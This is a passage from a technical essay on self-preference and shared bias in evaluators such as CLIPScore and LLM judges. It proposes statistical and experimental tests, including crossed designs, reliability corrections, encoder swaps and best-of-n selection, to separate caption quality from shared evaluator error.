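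These biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. The results held when the researchers controlled for length, and also when they replaced the human ratings with the average score from models outside the family.

The mixture of positive, negative and near-zero results makes it less likely that self-preference is universal than Koyama and colleagues' 12 positive scores might suggest. The studies don't contradict each other, though, because they used different tasks and models. Koyama and colleagues couldn't do the same analysis on their 54,000 captions because they had no human ratings of them.

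*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a newer text benchmark, measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. If a judge exceeds the human rate by eight points and the control judges exceed it by five, only three points count as self-preference. The other five are a bias that the judges share, which Philautia-Eval would have counted as quality. Self-preference measured this way was positive for most pairs of related models.

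*Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks only at whether judges prefer answers from other models in their own family, so no judge grades its own answers. It also records the probability each judge assigns to each answer, which makes it possible to test whether familiar wording explains family preference, as Koyama and colleagues' hypothesis would predict.

### What carries over to CLIPScore

CLIPScore can't have self-preference in this sense, because CLIP doesn't write captions. In a table like Koyama and colleagues', it would have a column but no row, so it would have no diagonal value. It also has no equivalent of the bias toward probable text, because CLIP compares two embeddings and doesn't estimate how likely a sentence is.

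CLIPScore could still favor captioners that use CLIP's encoder, because it can misread an image in the same way they do. Gemini may likewise have made the same mistake about a beekeeper when writing a caption and when judging it. The preferences among related multimodal models make this bias more plausible, but they are not good evidence that a shared image encoder is enough to cause it. The four Qwen-based models share a language model family but use different image encoders. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, favored LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP, almost as much as it favored LLaVA-NeXT, which also uses CLIP. Shared training data or a similar writing style would explain both preferences better than the encoder does.

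Koyama and colleagues' study included four models with CLIP encoders (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3.5-Vision and Molmo), but they did not analyze these as a group. They also did not use CLIPScore as an evaluator, although adding it would take little work because the captions already exist.

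## Tests that separate caption quality from shared bias

Scoring a captioner with more metrics can't show on its own whether CLIPScore overrates it. In the simple model of the score, if captioner i's quality were higher by some amount k, and every evaluator's bias toward it were lower by k, all the scores would stay the same:

$$\text{strictness}_j + (\text{quality}_i + k) + (\text{preference bias}_{ij} - k) = \text{score}_{ij}$$

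All the available metrics could overrate the same captioner, so their agreement doesn't prove that its captions are better. Ruling this out requires an outside measure of quality, usually human ratings. Without one, researchers have to assume that the average evaluator is right, as Koyama and colleagues did.

### A crossed test

Scores alone can reveal something more limited, which is that two evaluators disagree about a captioner. In a crossed test, a CLIP-based metric and a metric built on another encoder both score the same captioners, some with a CLIP encoder and some without. Here is an invented example in which captioner C uses CLIP's image encoder and captioner D uses a different one:

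| Evaluator | C | D | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based metric | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Metric on another encoder | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Human ratings | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A stricter metric lowers all scores equally, so strictness doesn't affect C's lead. Both metrics scored the same captions, so caption quality can't explain why the leads differ by 0.20. At least one metric must be biased, but the scores don't show which.

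C's true lead is 0.15 according to the human ratings, so the CLIP-based metric overstates it by 0.15 and the other metric understates it by 0.05. Without the human ratings, a researcher who treated the other metric as correct would have attributed the whole 0.20 difference between the metrics to error in the CLIP-based one.

The example assumes that all three rows use the same units, but CLIPScore and a five-point rating use different ones. A metric that spreads its scores more widely would exaggerate every lead. One solution is to calculate a conversion rate from captioners that have no connection to CLIP. In Kasai and colleagues' data, VinVL-large beat Up-Down by 0.37 rating points and by 0.038 on CLIPScore, so 0.1 rating points correspond to about 0.01 on CLIPScore.

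The test also needs many ratings because of that exchange rate. To detect a CLIPScore bonus of 0.01, researchers must measure the difference in human ratings with a margin of error well below 0.1 points. If the rating difference between two captions of the same image has a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error is about 0.09 with 500 images and about 0.04 with 2,000.

The test also needs several captioners of each kind. With only C and D, a metric might score C higher because of its plain style rather than its encoder. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a small crossed test with two language models, 5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. Luna judges scored Sonnet's answers 0.012 above Luna's, and Sonnet judges scored them only 0.003 above. If anything, each judge was harder on its own family than the other judge was. But a limitation stated in the paper is that a test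 with one model per family cannot separate self-preference from a reaction to that particular model.

When every judge scores every model's work, researchers can check whether a judge's apparent preference for its own work reflects quality. A larger study of this kind, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), found no significant self-preference among ten language models after accounting for quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Seven of the ten rated their own selections above those of other models, with the largest gap for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

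No one seems to have published a crossed test of CLIPScore that groups captioners by image encoder. Polaris and CapArena already contain human judgments of many captioners. To use them for this test, a researcher would need to look up each captioner's encoder and score the captions with CLIPScore and at least one unrelated metric.

### How noisy ratings create false bias

A crossed test compares averages over many captions. Another approach uses single captions, fitting a regression that predicts the metric's score from the human rating and a term for whether the captioner uses CLIP. If the metric scores CLIP-based captions higher than their ratings predict, the term is positive, which looks like bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used this kind of regression for language models.

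This can find bias in a perfectly fair metric, because human ratings are noisy. Their reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose CLIP-based captions are truly better by 1.0 on average, the metric measures quality exactly, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 among captions from the same group. Then:

1. A caption rated one point above its group's average is typically only 0.6 points better, because part of its high rating is luck. The regression therefore learns that one extra rating point is worth 0.6 on the metric.
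2. Luck averages out over a whole group, so the CLIP-based captions have ratings that are 1.0 higher on average. The regression expects their metric scores to be 0.6 higher.
3. Their metric scores are actually 1.0 higher. The regression attributes the remaining 0.4 to the CLIP encoder.

In general, for a fair metric,

$$\text{false bias} = (1 - \text{reliability}) \times \text{true quality gap}$$

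The error always favors the better group. CLIP's features often improve captions, so the error would tend to produce the result that critics of CLIPScore expect. If the CLIP-based captioners in a study were worse, the error would hide a real bias in their favor.

Collecting more captions makes the problem worse, because more data makes the false effect look more certain without making it smaller. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed this for research in general in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In one of their examples, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between sales and deaths. But when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a false link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

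They also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, though *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* disputes that pattern. The pattern doesn't arise here anyway, because anyone can look up which encoder a captioner uses. Instead, the false bias shrinks as the ratings become more reliable.

Comparing only captions with equal ratings doesn't avoid the problem. If C's captions are generally better than D's, a pair with equal ratings will often consist of a caption from C that was rated too low and one from D that was rated too high. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers in this way, treating two as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25. The scores were averages from two other language models, so they may also reflect biases that those models share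 with the judges under test.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three raters per answer, and the raters' agreement was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If 0.28 were the reliability of one rater, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.54, and nearly half of any real quality gap would be mistaken for bias. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because alpha can be low when most answers get the same high rating, and all three raters agreed 81% of the time.

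Noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain all of the apparent bias in how models rated themselves. It could explain why strong models such as GPT-4o seemed to overrate themselves, while Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest, seemed to underrate itself. But GPT-3.5 also seemed to overrate itself, and Llama's negative bias was much larger on faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between models.

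One remedy is to use more raters per caption. If one rater has reliability r and the raters' errors are independent, the average of m raters has reliability

$$\frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

| Raters per caption | Reliability | False bias when the true gap is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The other remedy is to correct for reliability. In the example, dividing the regression's 0.6 by the reliability of 0.6 gives 1.0, the true value of a rating point, and the false bias disappears. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the raters into two groups and checking how well the groups' ratings agree within each captioner's output. They can't do this with only one rating per caption, and Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. Assuming a reliability of 0.8 in the example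 would leave a bias of 0.25, so a paper would have to report that its conclusion depends on the assumed reliability.

### Changing only the image encoder

Captioners with and without CLIP usually also differ in language model and training data, and therefore in caption style and length. Retraining the same captioner with a different image encoder removes most of those differences.

Researchers already do this on a large scale for other purposes. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 image encoders with three small language models to make 210 multimodal models. They trained every model the same way, first training only the connector between the encoder and the language model, then the connector and the language model together. They compared the models on 11 tests, including captioning.

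They wanted to predict which encoders work well, not to test CLIPScore. But they released the trained models, so a researcher could caption the same images with all of them and compare CLIPScore with human ratings. If a shared encoder raises CLIPScore unfairly, models with CLIP encoders should get higher CLIPScores than other models whose captions people rate equally highly.

Changing a captioner's encoder can also change the quality of its captions. In *MM-SeR* (2025), a small captioner trained with CLIP scored 42.8 on CIDEr and 55.8 on CLAIR, a metric that asks a language model to compare captions with references. When trained with the image-only encoder DINOv2 instead, it scored 32.8 and 48.6. The CLIP version probably wrote better captions, so we would expect it to get a higher CLIPScore even without shared bias. The two versions are a well-matched pair for a crossed test, but the test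 would still need human ratings.

Swapping encoders also changes the training data. The original DINO was trained on 1.28 million images, a tiny fraction of CLIP's training set. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. The two models had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet classification (65.8% and 66.4%).

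Liu and colleagues then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5. The two versions did about equally well on most kinds of visual question, but the CLIP version did better on questions about text in images, scoring 47.5% to the other's 40.0%. They did not test captioning, but their pair of encoders would suit a test of CLIPScore because the two versions might write captions of similar quality, at least for photos without text. If CLIPScore then favored the CLIP version more than human ratings did, that would point to CLIP's training method, since both encoders were trained on the same images.

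A less demanding test could use the captioners that Moratelli and colleagues trained with CLIP's ResNet50, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 encoders. Their results are weak evidence that sharing CLIPScore's exact encoder, ViT-B/32, might add about 0.01 to a captioner's score. Rescoring the same captions with versions of CLIPScore that use ResNet50 and ViT-L/14 would check this. If the bonus is real, it should move to whichever captioner shares the metric's encoder. If the ViT-B/32 captioner keeps its advantage under all three versions, the more likely explanation is that its captions are better or that all three CLIP models give their style higher scores. Each captioner would need to be trained several times, because differences of 0.01 could come from chance in training.

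Even a perfect encoder swap can't detect a bias that affects captioners equally whether or not they use CLIP. Gender errors like FIBER's might reflect such a bias.

### Changing one fact in a caption

Another test changes a single fact in a caption, such as "left" to "right". The correct version is better by construction, so people only need to check the fact, not rate overall quality. FOIL and the gender-swap test work this way.

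The BEiTScore paper by Gomes and colleagues includes results on VALSE, a benchmark that covers several kinds of edit. The table shows how often each metric scored the correct caption above the wrong one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the edit changes | CLIPScore | BEiTScore (smaller version) | FLEUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object | 89.0 | 97.5 | 91.2 |
| An action | 82.3 | 81.6 | 87.7 |
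| Whether something is present | 74.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| One or several | 63.1 | 75.1 | 86.4 |
| A spatial relation | 60.6 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Who does what to whom | 59.8 | 90.4 | 87.7 |

CLIPScore detects wrong objects well but is not much better than chance at detecting swapped roles, such as "a cat chasing a dog" for an image of a dog chasing a cat. Gomes and colleagues trained BEiTScore on captions with similar edits. Without that training stage, it still scored 85.8% on swapped roles, but only 71.8% on spatial relations.

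FLEUR's results cast some doubt on the idea that the blind spot comes from the encoder. FLEUR also uses a CLIP encoder, yet it detects most of the edits that CLIPScore misses. Its encoder is the larger ViT-L/14, but CLIPScore gets only 62.6% on swapped roles with that same encoder. This fits the earlier sign that CLIP's patch vectors contain details missing from the single embedding that CLIPScore uses, although the weakness may also lie in CLIP's text encoder. FLEUR's language model may also reject some wrong captions because they sound implausible, without using the image.

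These percentages measure only the metric's weaknesses. To find a weakness that the metric shares with captioners, researchers need mistakes that captioners made. They could collect captions with errors about direction, roles or number from CLIP-based captioners and from unrelated ones, and write a corrected version of each that changes only the wrong fact. They could then test whether CLIPScore more often gives the wrong version the higher score when a CLIP-based captioner made the mistake.

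In an invented example, CLIPScore scores the wrong version higher for 55% of 200 errors by CLIP-based captioners and 40% of 200 errors by other captioners. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points, so it would be reasonable evidence of a shared blind spot. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divides such rates instead of subtracting them, which here would give about 1.4, where 1 means no favoritism. The paper also leaves models from the judge's own family out of the comparison group. For CLIPScore, that would mean excluding captioners that use other versions of CLIP.

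The errors being compared should be equally hard to detect. CLIP-based captioners might make more of their mistakes on dark or cluttered photos, which would confuse any metric. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* shows how much difficulty can matter. On one set of tasks, Gemma 2 9B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 43.5% of being better, but only 22.9 points remained after subtracting what it gave other models' worse answers to the same questions. A caption test can apply a similar control by using images on which both kinds of captioner made the same type of mistake.

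This is the most direct test of a shared blind spot, but it covers only the kinds of error that researchers think to look for. It also doesn't measure how much the blind spot raises a captioner's average score, which depends on how often the captioner makes the error in normal use and how many points CLIPScore should have taken off for it.

### Picking the best of n captions

One test is to have a captioner write n different captions for an image and keep the one with the highest CLIPScore. The CLIPScore of the chosen captions has to rise as n grows, so the test measures whether human ratings and a held-out evaluator's scores rise too.

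Suppose, in another invented example, that 40% of the variation in CLIPScore among an image's candidate captions reflects quality. Another 20% comes from errors that the held-out evaluator also makes, and the last 40% from errors that only CLIP makes. If these parts are independent and follow bell curves, the average gains, in standard deviations of CLIPScore, are:

| Captions to choose from | CLIPScore | Held-out evaluator | Human ratings |
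|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The captions improve, but by much less than CLIPScore suggests. The held-out evaluator also overstates the improvement, because a third of its gain comes from errors it shares with CLIP. Only the human ratings show this, so a team that relied on the held-out evaluator alone would conclude that most of the gain was real.

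When CLIPScore selects the best of n captions and n is large, the winner may be an odd caption that exploits a weakness in CLIP, so human ratings could level off or fall while CLIPScore keeps rising. Testing several values of n would show where this happens. Developers who use CLIPScore to choose captions could then keep n below the point where ratings start to fall.

The closest published experiment is Kovacs and colleagues' study of translation, but they always picked from 128 candidates, so the results don't show at what number of candidates the metrics stopped being useful. No one seems to have published an equivalent experiment for CLIPScore with human ratings.

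The best-of-n test measures the effect of selecting captions with CLIP. It can't show whether CLIPScore overrates captions from ClipCap or LLaVA, which are not selected this way. It also underestimates the damage that training on CLIPScore can do, because an ordinary captioner will rarely produce a candidate as strange as "motion stance ear stance".

### Choosing a held-out evaluator

A held-out evaluator must have played no part in building, training or selecting the captioner. It can meet this requirement and still make the same mistakes as CLIP, so ideally it would also differ from CLIP in its image encoder, training data and training objective.

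Research on image classifiers suggests that models tend to make the most different mistakes when they differ in both training objective and data. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 models. To compare mistakes fairly, they mostly used models of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one model in a pair got right. Retraining the same model from a new random start produced the smallest differences, followed in increasing order by changing the training settings, the architecture, the objective and the dataset.

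*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared the embeddings of 64 vision models and found the greatest similarity among models trained on image-text pairs, as CLIP was. Models with similar embeddings don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but together these results suggest that a larger or newer CLIP model is a weak check on CLIPScore. The table lists some alternatives.

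| Evaluator | Connection to CLIP | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-S | A fine-tuned CLIP | Has rated captions damaged by CLIPScore training above normal ones |
| CLIPScore's formula with Apple's model | Different weights and data, similar training | Still compares one image embedding with one text embedding |
| FLEUR | Uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder | May favor captions written by LLaVA |
| UMIC | Built on UNITER, not CLIP | Missed plausible errors as often as CLIPScore |
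| BEiTScore | Built on BEiT-3 | Learned from human ratings in Polaris and Nebula |
| CIDEr and SPICE | None | Need references and favor their style |

BEiTScore is one of the more promising candidates. Gomes and colleagues built it from a version of BEiT-3 trained to answer questions about images. Unlike CLIP, BEiT-3 processes the image and caption together, and it learned by filling in hidden parts of images and texts.

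BEiTScore's independence still needs checking. BEiT-3 represents images as discrete tokens, and Yang and colleagues note that some recent tools for making such tokens also learn to match images with texts, as CLIP does. BEiTScore's human ratings also cover captions from BLIP-2, so a test of BLIP-2 would not be fully held out.

BEiTScore has weaknesses too. On Winoground, an evaluator has to match two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. The smaller version of BEiTScore matched everything correctly in 18.3% of the examples, barely above the 16.7% expected by chance, and the larger version did so in 34.5%. CLIPScore got 8.5% and people got 85.5%.

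Even the most accurate evaluator may share errors with the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models that shared neither.

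*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Both studies are about text, but multimodal judges contain language models, so a panel of the best judges may share biases that averaging their scores won't remove.

Overlapping web data is the hardest connection to avoid. A caption evaluator has to learn how words relate to images, and the largest source for that is the web. DINO learns from images alone, so it avoids web text but can't score captions without further training on images with text. If web captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, or usually describe nurses as women, evaluators with very different designs may learn the same gap or stereotype. Testing on unpublished photographs, as Hessel and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this.

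Researchers can measure how often two metrics fail on the same captions instead of guessing from how the models were built. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's test with plausible wrong answers, CLIPScore and UMIC each failed about 46% of the time. Both would fail on the same caption about 21% of the time if their failures were unrelated, and 46% of the time if they always failed together. The published percentages don't include this overlap, but anyone with the individual scores could calculate it. Some overlap is inevitable because some captions are hard for every metric, so it is more useful to compare the overlap across several pairs of evaluators.

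### What to report alongside CLIPScore

Since some captioners now contain CLIP or learn from its scores, readers need more than the pair of metrics that Hessel and colleagues recommended to interpret a high CLIPScore. A paper that reports one should include:

- The exact CLIP model behind the score, the words placed before the caption, and the share of captions that run past CLIP's 77-token limit.
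- The captioner's image encoder, and every other use of CLIP in the system. That includes filtering training data, acting as a reward, choosing between versions of the captioner and picking the final caption. If a program picks from several candidates, the paper should say how many.
- Scores from at least one reference-based metric and one evaluator without a CLIP encoder, with an account of what that evaluator learned from. Separate figures are more informative than a sum such as CLIPScore plus CIDEr.
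- The average length of the captions and some examples chosen at random, which would expose repeated words and broken endings that an average score can hide.
- Margins of error that cover both the choice of images and repeated training runs.
- Human ratings for a sample of captions if the paper claims that one captioner is better than another mainly because of CLIPScore. The paper should give the number of raters per caption and the reliability of their ratings.
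- The captions themselves, so that other researchers can score them again with evaluators that don't exist yet.
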